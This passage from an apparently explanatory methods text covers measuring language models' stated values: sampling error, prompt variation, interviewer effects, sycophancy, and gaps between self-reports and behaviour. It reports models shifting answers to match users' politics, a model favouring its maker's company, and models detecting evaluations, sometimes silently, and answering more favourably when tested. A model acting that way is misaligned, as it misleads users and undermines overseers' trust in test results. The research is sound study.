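More runs give a better estimate of one quantity, the probability of an answer given this model, this form and these settings. If that probability is p and the runs are independent, the standard error of the observed share over R runs is √(p(1 − p)/R). With p = 0.73, the standard error is 0.14 for 10 runs and 0.04 for 100. A small number of runs is especially weak evidence that a model never gives some answer. Ten "No" answers in 10 runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that says "Yes" up to 26% of the time. With 100 "No" answers in 100 runs, that limit falls to 3%.

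### How to spread a hundred calls

A claim about a model's stance has to hold across forms, so the form of the question is another source of error. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the acceptability of the white lie from 1 to 10, using P forms and R runs of each. Let s(form) be the standard deviation of the forms' true averages, and s(run) the standard deviation of repeated runs within one form. If the forms are a random sample of the forms she would accept as equivalent, the variance of her overall average is

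s²(form)/P + s²(run)/(PR)

More runs reduce only the second term. To see what this means in practice, let s(form) be 1 and s(run) be 0.5.

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 form, 100 runs | 100 | 1.00 |
| 5 forms, 20 runs each | 100 | 0.45 |
| 20 forms, 5 runs each | 100 | 0.23 |
| 100 forms, 1 run each | 100 | 0.11 |
| 20 forms, 1 run each | 20 | 0.25 |
| 1 form, 10,000 runs | 10,000 | 1.00 |

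If a researcher uses one form and treats her 100 answers as independent evidence about the stance, she will calculate a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 0.05. With an average rating of 4.0, she will report a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 4.1. The true standard error is 1.00, which gives an interval of about 2 to 6. She cannot discover this from her data, because answers to a single form contain no information about how much forms differ.

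Survey statisticians call this problem clustering. Repeated runs of the same form are not independent, just as interviews with a hundred members of one family do not provide a hundred independent opinions about a country. Clustering also affects the better designs. If the researcher pools her 100 answers from 20 forms and ignores which form each came from, she will get a standard error of about 0.11, about half the true value of 0.23, because the answers carry only about as much information as 24 independent ones. Averaging the runs within each form and calculating the standard error from the 20 averages corrects this.

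By the formula, it is always better to use a fixed number of calls on more forms than on more runs per form. Researchers still need repeated runs to tell variation between forms from chance and to find out whether an answer recurs. Two to five runs of each form in a pilot study are enough for a rough estimate of both kinds of variation. The spread within forms gives s(run), and subtracting s²(run)/R from the variance of the form averages gives s²(form).

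The forms also have to differ in ways likely to affect answers. Kamal and colleagues found that synonyms hardly affected answers, while option order affected them a great deal. Twenty versions that swap "acceptable" for "permissible" and always list "No" first would produce a small s(form) and a narrow interval, even though every answer would include any effect of that order.

A claim about honesty in general needs a further term. With I items, P forms of each and R runs of each form, the variance becomes

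s²(item)/I + s²(form)/(IP) + s²(run)/(IPR)

where s(item) is the standard deviation between questions about honesty. A study that asks only about white lies has I = 1, and the first term stays at its full size however many forms and runs the researcher adds.

### Telling models apart

Researchers often want to compare models or place them on a scale. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) places five GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses answers to ten survey questions to give each country two coordinates. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

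Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the study with twelve models and asked whether the positions were distinguishable from noise. They put the ten questions to each model under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen". They also ran one of the prompts ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws. For each model m and question q, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

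NSR(m, q) = (s_seed + s_prompt) / s_models

The numerator is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds plus the standard deviation across prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, and the median was 0.87. Tone alone moved a Mistral model by as much as 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved one Qwen model by at most 0.11. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, so the broad finding of Tao and colleagues held up, but the exact coordinates are much less trustworthy.

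The prompts told each model to answer as a human being, so the study measured how models portray an ordinary person, not which norms they accept themselves. The descriptions of this person are also not quite equivalent. A model could reasonably answer differently as an average person than as a world citizen, but the ratio counts that difference as noise.

A more basic weakness is that the ratio's denominator depends on which other models are in the study. Suppose a model's noise on the white-lie question is 0.6 and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is 1.2, and the model fails. If adding a few very permissive models raises the standard deviation to 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the model passes, although its answers haven't changed. If every model gave nearly the same average, the ratio would be very large, even though agreement among models would be a finding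 in itself.

A large denominator can hide instability. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its reference-prompt answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models disagreed widely on that question, which made the denominator large.

The numerator is not comparable across providers. Nguyen and Ahmad measured variation across seeds at temperature 1 for the open models and at the default temperature for OpenAI's. For Sonnet 4.6 it was zero by design, because Anthropic's service offers no seed setting and they used deterministic settings. They acknowledge that this understates Claude's noise, but they could have measured it without a seed by running ten ordinary repeats at the default temperature. For the OpenAI models, the formula counts chance variation twice, because the answers to the 30 prompts were also sampled at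 the default temperature and s_prompt already includes it.

Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the total noise, which Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge by calling the sum a conservative upper bound. If the sources of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares. Calculated that way from the published figures, about 37 of the 117 pairs have a ratio above 1, instead of 49. The most extreme ratio, 5.56, is for AceGPT, an Arabic-focused model, on abortion, and is based on five usable answers across seeds and nine across prompts.

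Even a correct ratio above 1 would apply only to single answers, and averages are more precise. On abortion, GPT-4o had a ratio of 1.38 and a standard deviation of 0.98 across 29 usable prompts. If those prompts were independent, the standard error of its average would be 0.98/√29, or 0.18, well below the standard deviation of 1.46 between models. But the prompts come in only three tones, so they are clustered and the true standard error is probably larger.

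A researcher who wants to know whether two models differ on white lies can compare them directly. She gives both models the same twenty forms, subtracts one model's average from the other's on each form, and calculates the standard error from the twenty differences. If a form shifts both models' answers by the same amount, the shift cancels out, and the result doesn't depend on which other models she included.

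## Interviewer effects: who asks, and in what conversation

A researcher can put twenty versions of the white-lie question to a model a hundred times and still test only one kind of asker, an anonymous person who types the question and nothing else. A user who first mentions that she is a priest, or that a friend lied to her last week, might get a different answer. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect, meaning a change in answers caused by who seems to be asking, how they ask, or what came before. In a classic 1968 Detroit study, Howard Schuman and Jean Converse found that Black residents expressed less hostility towards white people and less support for militant protest when the interviewer was white than when the interviewer was Black. The interviewer's race made little difference on many other questions.

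A model in a text chat can't see who is typing, but any of the text it receives can affect its answers, as the interviewer's appearance affected respondents' answers in Detroit.

| What may affect the answer | White-lie example |
|---|---|
| The user's stated identity | "I'm a priest." |
| The user's stated opinion | "I think kind lies are fine." |
| Pressure on follow-up | "Just give me a straight answer." |
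| Earlier turns | Ten minutes of complaints about a dishonest friend |
| Stored memory | A note from last month's chat that the user's sister lied to her |
| The system prompt | An instruction to be warm and supportive |
| The language | The same question in Korean |

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to match its answer to the user's apparent views, explains some of these effects but not all. A change of language, for example, may reveal nothing about the user's views.

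### Who the user is and whom the model plays

If an interviewer tells a model "I am a priest" and its answer changes, the model may be adapting to its listener. "You are a priest" instead assigns the model a role, so a changed answer may show only that it can portray a priest.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) compared the two using 17 items from a German government survey of environmental attitudes. They scored the answers from 0 to 10 on emotional concern and, separately, on beliefs about the environment. They then gave the model a professional role, such as chief financial officer or environmental campaigner, and measured the straight-line distance between its positions with and without the role. The table gives the average distance over six roles for three models, then the distance between the midpoints of the two sets of answers.

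| Model | "You are a…" | "I am a…" | Between the midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |

These shifts are sizeable, given that all 31 models in the wider study scored between about 6 and 10. Claude moved further when the prompt described the user than when it assigned a role.

The assigned roles moved GPT-5.2 about 1.7 times as far as the user descriptions did. The figure of 0.10 in the last column doesn't show this because a midpoint averages over all six roles, which cancels out shifts in opposite directions. Kunkel and colleagues relied on that column when they concluded that the difference between "I am" and "You are" mattered least for GPT-5.2.

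A more serious problem is that many of the survey's items are in the first person. One begins "It worries me when I think about" and goes on to the state of the environment that later generations will inherit. After "I am a CFO", a model could reasonably take "me" to mean the CFO and answer on her behalf. That would be a misunderstanding about whose attitudes the questionnaire is meant to measure, not flattery. The question "Is it acceptable to lie to a friend?" avoids this ambiguity because it contains no "I".

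Kunkel and colleagues mention that personal details commonly reach a model through custom instructions and session memory, but they tested only details given in a sentence in the prompt. The effect of stored memory on answers about values is therefore still unknown. Researchers can avoid any such effect by using the API, where a conversation normally starts empty, or by turning memory off in the app.

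### Separating identity from opinion

A user can reveal her politics by arguing for a position or by naming a group that usually holds it. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied the two independently. They started from 450 American policy dilemmas and had GPT-4.1 write a short news item for each, with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules bring more investment in renewable energy and higher costs for manufacturers. Thirteen models then commented on the news under four conditions:

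- the news item alone
- the news item and a description of the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives"
- the news item and a first-person opinion, with nothing about who holds it
- the news item with both the group and the opinion

Three model judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The effect of a condition is its score minus the score for the news item alone.

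All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's group, although the user had expressed no view. To compare models, the researchers took the gap between each model's shift towards the right and its shift towards the left. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points with group labels and −5.2 with stated opinions, so it moved away from the opinions users stated. For Llama 3.3, it was 4.6 with labels and 10.3 with opinions. Across the models, sensitivity to labels and sensitivity to opinions had a rank correlation of −0.76. Thirteen models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but a test that used only stated opinions would have missed how strongly Kimi responds to group labels.

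The effects of a user's group and opinion also can't simply be added together. When users gave both, the average size of the shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 for the sum of the separate shifts. In some cases where the two conflicted, the group had the larger effect. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" argued for the left-wing side, Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS both moved almost 7 points to the right. A researcher who wants to know how a model answers a priest who defends white lies therefore has to test that combination.

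Assigning the model a political role changed its stance but had little effect on its sensitivity to the user's details. In five models, the role explained roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in stance, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far those details moved the answer.

A single transcript may not reveal these effects. With the news alone, judges said that 18% of the comments treated one side as the only defensible one. The share rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion but only to 30% when the user gave a group label, so many comments that a label had shifted must still have looked balanced.

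The prompt probably made the label effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. It included the background of the user the model was writing for and an instruction not to mention it, which a model could take as a request to tailor the comment discreetly. The scores are also approximate, since the judges' ratings correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings of 100 comments.

### An audit that counts refusals

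Users in real conversations tend to reveal their views a little at a time. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, reproduced this with scripted users in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Each user made small talk and disclosed a randomly assigned position over seven messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a baseline condition, the user asked the question immediately. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user.

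Timoneda calls the user's position an identity, but the users revealed it by stating views on the topic, so this is an opinion effect in Fu and colleagues' terms.

Two model judges first decided whether each answer took a position. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. The judges then scored the remaining answers. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases.

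| System | Refusals on abortion | Average position, lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No positions taken |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in at most 5% of its answers to any other group. Most of the evidence about its stances therefore comes from one group, which makes them hard to compare across users. Timoneda tests how much this matters by replacing each refusal with whichever extreme score would most weaken or strengthen the link between the user's position and the system's. For GPT, the estimated shift towards the user is 0.79 points per step on the five-step identity scale, and it stays between 0.32 and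 1.08 after these replacements. For Claude, the estimate is 0.30, but it could be anything from −2.55 to 2.59. The audit shows that Claude answered some users more often than others, but it does not show that Claude changed its position to suit them.

Several systems had also taken sides before the direct question. On the abortion scale, DeepSeek's replies to the user's last statement averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal users. It then declined to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions. A researcher who codes only the final answer would miss the earlier agreement, which also becomes part of the text the model uses to generate later answers.

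Timoneda's comparison of two releases of xAI's Grok shows how averages can mislead. He ran the same abortion script with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. If refusals count as 5, the midpoint of the scale, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72. From these averages alone, a reader would conclude that both systems are moderate and hardly differ.

When the models took a position, the two releases gave very different answers. Grok 3 followed its users in both directions, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer followed liberals, and its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 depending on the turn. It still followed conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones. The two releases also responded differently to pressure. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of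 its answers until the user pressed a second time, when it took one with 56% of strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of strongly liberal users at the first request.

Scoring refusals as a number can shrink the measured difference between groups. Suppose a model declines 80% of the time with each of two groups, and its other answers average 2 with one group and 8 with the other. If researchers score each refusal as 5, the averages become 4.4 and 5.6, and the gap falls from 6 points to 1.2.

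The comparison is limited because one judge scored both releases, Timoneda did not preregister the February data, and nobody outside xAI knows whether the company intended the change. But the releases differed so much in whom they answered, and how, that the result still deserves attention.

### The language of the interview

Researchers who want a model's answers in several languages sometimes keep the question in English and tell the model to reply as a native speaker. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether this gives the same result as translating the question. They gave eight models 600 questions about friends, family, relationships and work from an advice forum. In one condition, the model read and answered the question in one of 12 languages. In the other, it answered the English question as a native speaker of that language.

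One user asked about a boyfriend who responds to every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, not to attack him. When it wrote in English while playing a Korean speaker, it suggested telling him that they would solve nothing if he couldn't listen.

The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct course such as mediation or compromise. They chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in ordinary English, 32.3% when playing a native speaker, and 28.8% when working in the other language. On average, then, assigning the role reduced confrontation only about a third as much as changing the language did. In most of the languages, the models chose confrontation more often when playing a native speaker than when working in the language itself. Keeping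 only the closest translations did not reverse the difference in any of the 12 languages.

Neither condition shows how Koreans would answer, and Won and Hu do not claim otherwise. In a study of the model itself, the interview language is another condition, and assigning the model a role is a poor substitute for changing the language. Language can also affect whether a model answers at all. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, but 19% when asked in English.

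Translation adds a difficulty for moral items. In the white-lie question, for example, a harsher or milder word for "lie" changes the question. Ye and colleagues note that models' scores on psychological tests often differ between languages, and that researchers have to separate the model's own biases from translation problems and cultural differences. Comparing two independent translations of each item would at least show how much the choice of words affects the model's answers.

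### When the interview looks like a test

People in experiments often guess what the researcher is looking for and adjust their behaviour, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. They also tend to give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. A chatbot that detects a questionnaire might change its answers in similar ways.

Some evidence suggests that models answer differently when they suspect they are being tested. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of model-generated characters, cites earlier work in which several model families gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. Ye and colleagues describe a related pattern in which models avoid claiming less admirable values, such as the pursuit of pleasure, in direct self-reports but reveal them in response to indirect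 prompts. The indirect prompts also differ from the questionnaires in other ways, so suspicion of a test is only one possible explanation.

Flynn (2026), in *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe*, found no such effect. He gave models moral questions based on his own science-fiction novels, for example about a robot child in pain, and repeated the exercise with four open models after telling them it was a test. None of their 16 scores changed. But the scores rated the depth of the reasoning from 0 to 3, so a model could change its verdict and still get the same score. The models may also have recognised the original questions as a test, in which case telling them gave them no new information.

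Recent models often detect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

The blogger cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that noticing a test is different from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during its own tests and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema, the company said little about which way those choices had changed, or by how much. A social scientist needs to know both. If a model suspects a test in every run but would give the same answer anyway, its suspicion poses no problem for a study of white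 lies.

Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested won't settle whether a model recognized the test. In the tests that IAPS cites, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

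Suspicion can also grow during an interview. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave models characters to play and presented each character with a series of moral scenarios in one conversation. A sceptical character remarked on the "lightning round" of questions and asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethical framework. Later it speculated that the purpose was to see whether its advice varied between scenarios, a reasonable guess about many consistency studies. Each scenario ran only once per character, so this example doesn't show how often such suspicion arises.

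### Is adapting to the asker noise or part of the norm?

Suppose a model tells a priest that white lies to friends are wrong and tells a comedian that they are fine. On one view, this is measurement error or worse, because the question concerns friends in general and the asker's job is no reason for a different answer. If a model affirms a rule only to people who already accept it, the model does not seem to hold that rule.

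A researcher can test whether a model sides with the narrator by describing the same lie twice, first as told by a woman who lied about her friend's novel and then as told by the friend. If the model approves when the liar is asking and disapproves when the friend is asking, it has given opposite verdicts on the same act. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures this tendency on 1,391 everyday advice posts and distinguishes it from consistency when the options are reordered. A model could pass every test of option order and still side with the narrator.

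The opposing view starts from the fact that these changes are systematic, so more runs won't average them away. Timoneda argues that a system's political behaviour consists of its policy about whom to answer and what to say to them. The pattern across his topics supports him. All six systems followed the user's taste on pineapple pizza, but all six condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with it. A person who did the same would be consistent, and her sense of when to give way would be part of her values.

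Variation between askers is sometimes the best evidence of a value. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst while mentioning a possible investment. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. This apparent preference for the company that made the model is visible only when answers to different askers are compared.

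Researchers can resolve much of the disagreement by identifying exactly what changed. If the user says that her friend has begged for an honest opinion, the case itself is different, and a different verdict is appropriate. If she is upset and the model gives the same verdict more gently, only its manner has changed. The difficult cases are those in which the verdict changes because of something irrelevant to the act, such as the user's politics. Treating that change as part of the norm would mean accepting a rule that conservatives may lie to their friends and liberals may not, which hardly anyone would defend.

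The effect of a user's culture on the answer is harder to classify. If a user says that people in her community expect polite lies and the model answers "Yes, that's fine", the answer may accurately describe her community's norm. Asking separately for the model's own verdict would show whether the two agree.

An answer that changes with the asker is rarely statistical noise, but it often rules out the claim a researcher wanted to make. If a model approves of white lies when the user admits to having told one, she can't write that it opposes them regardless of who asks. She can still report that it approves under that condition, which is a real regularity and perhaps more useful to know about a chatbot. The model may also be approving to spare the user's feelings, which would itself be a white lie.

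### Designs that measure the effect

Measuring an interviewer effect requires a baseline in which the user reveals nothing. Timoneda's baseline has a weakness, because its conversations began with the question while the others began with seven messages of chat. On climate change, Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 out of 10 in its first answers to anonymous users. With users who strongly accepted the scientific evidence, it averaged 8.35 over three answers. Agreement with the user can't explain that drop, so the longer conversation may have had an effect. Adding a second baseline, with a neutral chat of the same length before the question, would solve the problem.

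The researcher assigns asker profiles at random and uses the same question wordings in every condition. She should vary the asker's identity and opinion separately and also include some combinations. She has to keep the system prompt fixed, since its tone alone can change a model's answers. Her follow-up questions should press for an answer without suggesting one.

Effects measured on one model do not reliably predict effects on another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 personal attributes in small open models that answered in assigned roles. They measured how training changed the influence of each attribute, then used the pattern from one model to predict another. The borrowed pattern added little or nothing to predictions beyond a single adjustment for the new model's overall responsiveness. After the prompt's wording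 changed, fresh measurements predicted better than the rescaled borrowed pattern in all six pairs of models tested. These results concern roles assigned to the model, not users, but they give no support for subtracting a standard correction for who is asking.

Researchers should conduct each run of each item in a new session with memory off, so that earlier answers and accumulating signs of a test cannot affect the result. To study the effect of earlier turns, they can write those turns themselves and randomise them.

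Fifty conversations per condition, as in Timoneda's audit, are enough to detect only large effects. If about half of the runs in each of two conditions yield approval of the lie, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10. Such a comparison could easily miss a true difference of less than about 20 percentage points. With 200 conversations per condition, the standard error falls to 0.05.

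The results need a row for every condition and a column for answers that take no side. Here is how they might look for 100 runs per condition, with invented numbers:

| What the user says first | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Both sides or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Neutral chat of the same length | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| "I told my friend her bad novel was good" | 45 | 10 | 45 |
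| "My friend told me my bad novel was good" | 5 | 60 | 35 |

The separate rows show that the model leans against the lie when it has no information about the user, and otherwise mostly sides with whoever is telling the story. Pooling all four conditions hides this pattern, because 18% of the runs accept the lie and 37% reject it, which looks like a mild stance against white lies.

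## Whether stated norms predict what a model does

A model whose answers consistently reject white lies, across wordings and users, may still write one on request, such as a thank-you note to a user's friend that calls a hideous scarf lovely. Before a researcher can say that the model follows a norm against white lies, she has to show that its answers predict its behavior, a property called predictive validity.

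Whether the note breaks the norm depends on whose lie it is. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". A note drafted for a user arguably belongs in this category too, since the user will sign it. If so, Claude could write the note without breaking Anthropic's rule about Claude's own assertions, but it would still be helping with something it had called wrong. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether she is studying the model's own white lies, its help with users' lies, or its advice about them. The question about lying to a friend most closely matches the model's advice about users' lies.

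### What counts as conduct

Researchers use the word "behaviour" for several things, some of which are much closer to ordinary use of a chatbot than others.

| Conduct | White-lie version | Nearness to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | Picking one of four replies to a friend with a bad novel | Low, because users rarely supply the options |
| Laboratory task | A game in which an honest report costs points | Low |
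| Forced advice | Telling a user in two sentences whether to lie | Moderate |
| Text for a user | Drafting the thank-you note | High, if the request resembles real ones |
| Action as an agent | Answering the friend's email on the user's behalf | High, for models that people use this way |

A choice in an imaginary scenario has no consequences, so it is still partly a statement about what one would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoided this problem by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences and tended to avoid tasks that required ethical judgments. Audit studies also measure conduct, for example by having a model make decisions about named people.

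Laboratory tasks predict people's behaviour imperfectly too. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), how people behave in laboratory games is only moderately related to how they behave in the field.

### Personality scores and a questionnaire built for models

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models two human questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology, in which they played a card game that measures risk-taking, matched social groups with good or bad words, rated their confidence in factual answers, and judged moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them.

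The researchers based their predictions on studies of people, for example that extraverts take more risks. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user.

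The questionnaire could be the cause. Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, and the Big Five may not describe how models differ. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. The answers to the directly worded items fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

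To measure conduct, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited these behaviours without requiring them, and collected five replies to each request from each of the 25 models, 2,500 in all. Three model judges rated every reply, and a panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
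|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of this weak correlation, because a rating with reliability r can still correlate with another measure at up to about √r. The guardedness ratings had a reliability of 0.62, which allows a correlation of up to about 0.79, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, whereas people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

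Verbosity is a partial exception. Its ratings had a reliability of 0.31, which limits the correlation to about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that. But with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

The self-reports were also inconsistent with one another. Contreras wrote some items as short scenarios with four options, meant to measure the same tendencies as the direct statements. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −0.07. Some of the problem therefore lies in the questionnaire itself, apart from any comparison with conduct.

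### When the judge is also a model

On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire predicted how responsive the models were.

The judges may share the other models' idea of a good assistant. Contreras ruled out some simpler explanations by showing that the link between self-reports and judges' scores held after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The evidence is still thin, because the difference between the two correlations rests on a single test (p = 0.04) that was not corrected for the other comparisons. One underlying trait could also still explain all three sets of scores.

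In a study of white lies, a model might call itself honest and then write a flattering note, and a judge model trained in a similar way might classify the note as honest because it is kind and tactful. This risk is serious enough that the study should guard against it.

### Matching the statement to the situation

A general statement such as "I am honest" leaves open what the model should do about the scarf. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this ambiguity with a method called STAR. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about advice. "I try to see the other person's side" would become "I recommend that people try to see the other person's side." They then generated scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the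 statement and one that goes against it.

Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. To test the checkers, the researchers attached the wrong statements to 100 scenarios, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. The evidence that scenarios match their statements in content is therefore much stronger than in most of this literature.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-reports with advice in 25 models, using only scenarios on which people disagreed, to avoid cases with an obviously right answer. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results are hard to compare, because the middle of a rating scale and a 50% rate of impulsive advice need not represent the same degree of impulsiveness. The models' rankings provide stronger evidence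 of a mismatch, since their order on the questionnaire often differed from their order in the scenarios. Within some models, stronger agreement with a statement even went with less advice in line with it. The researchers show these patterns in charts but give no overall correlation, so the size of the gap between self-reports and advice is uncertain.

Models also had to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences, because most of them hedged without that instruction.

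### VALACT-15K

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared models with people. They took 3,000 requests for advice about work, money, study, relationships and ethics from Reddit. Two models wrote actions to express each of the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and the researchers arranged these actions into a dataset of 15,000 four-option questions called VALACT-15K. Ten models answered the questions, and 47 Americans each answered about 110 of them. Both the models and the people also completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with various priorities and asks how similar the respondent is to each.

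This gives each respondent ten questionnaire scores and ten shares of choices. The two sets correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The difference between these correlations means little, because each was calculated from only ten pairs of values. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval around 0.32 would run from about −0.39 to 0.79.

The models did understand what the values required. When the researchers told four of them to pick the action that best fitted a named value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. But the scenarios may not measure what a model itself values. All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00, and their average profile correlated with the average person's at 0.99. The choices may partly reflect the quality of the options, because if the action written for benevolence is usually the most sensible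 advice, respondents with quite different priorities will choose it.

Huang and colleagues also measured prompt sensitivity by wording each task five ways and calculating the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios. A questionnaire score that averages 4.0 would typically vary by about 0.37 between wordings. A single scenario is probably less stable than this comparison suggests, because the scenario figures average over thousands of questions and the questionnaire has only 40 statements. The two measures also use different scales, which affects the coefficient.

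### Conduct as an agent

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats conduct as how a model carries out an everyday task with a web search tool, a code tool and a simulated user. The researchers ran each of 18 models three times on each of 86 tasks. They selected a model judge by comparing its labels with people's, then used it to classify each record on 23 habits, such as when the agent asks questions and what it does when the user's requirements conflict.

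The researchers then asked 14 of the models to pick their own typical behaviour for each habit. The models' answers matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The match rate ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because many of the models behave alike. A model could score above 33.3% by describing a typical chatbot, with no information specific to itself. A better test would compare each self-report with the most common behaviour among the other models.

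### When self-reports do predict behaviour

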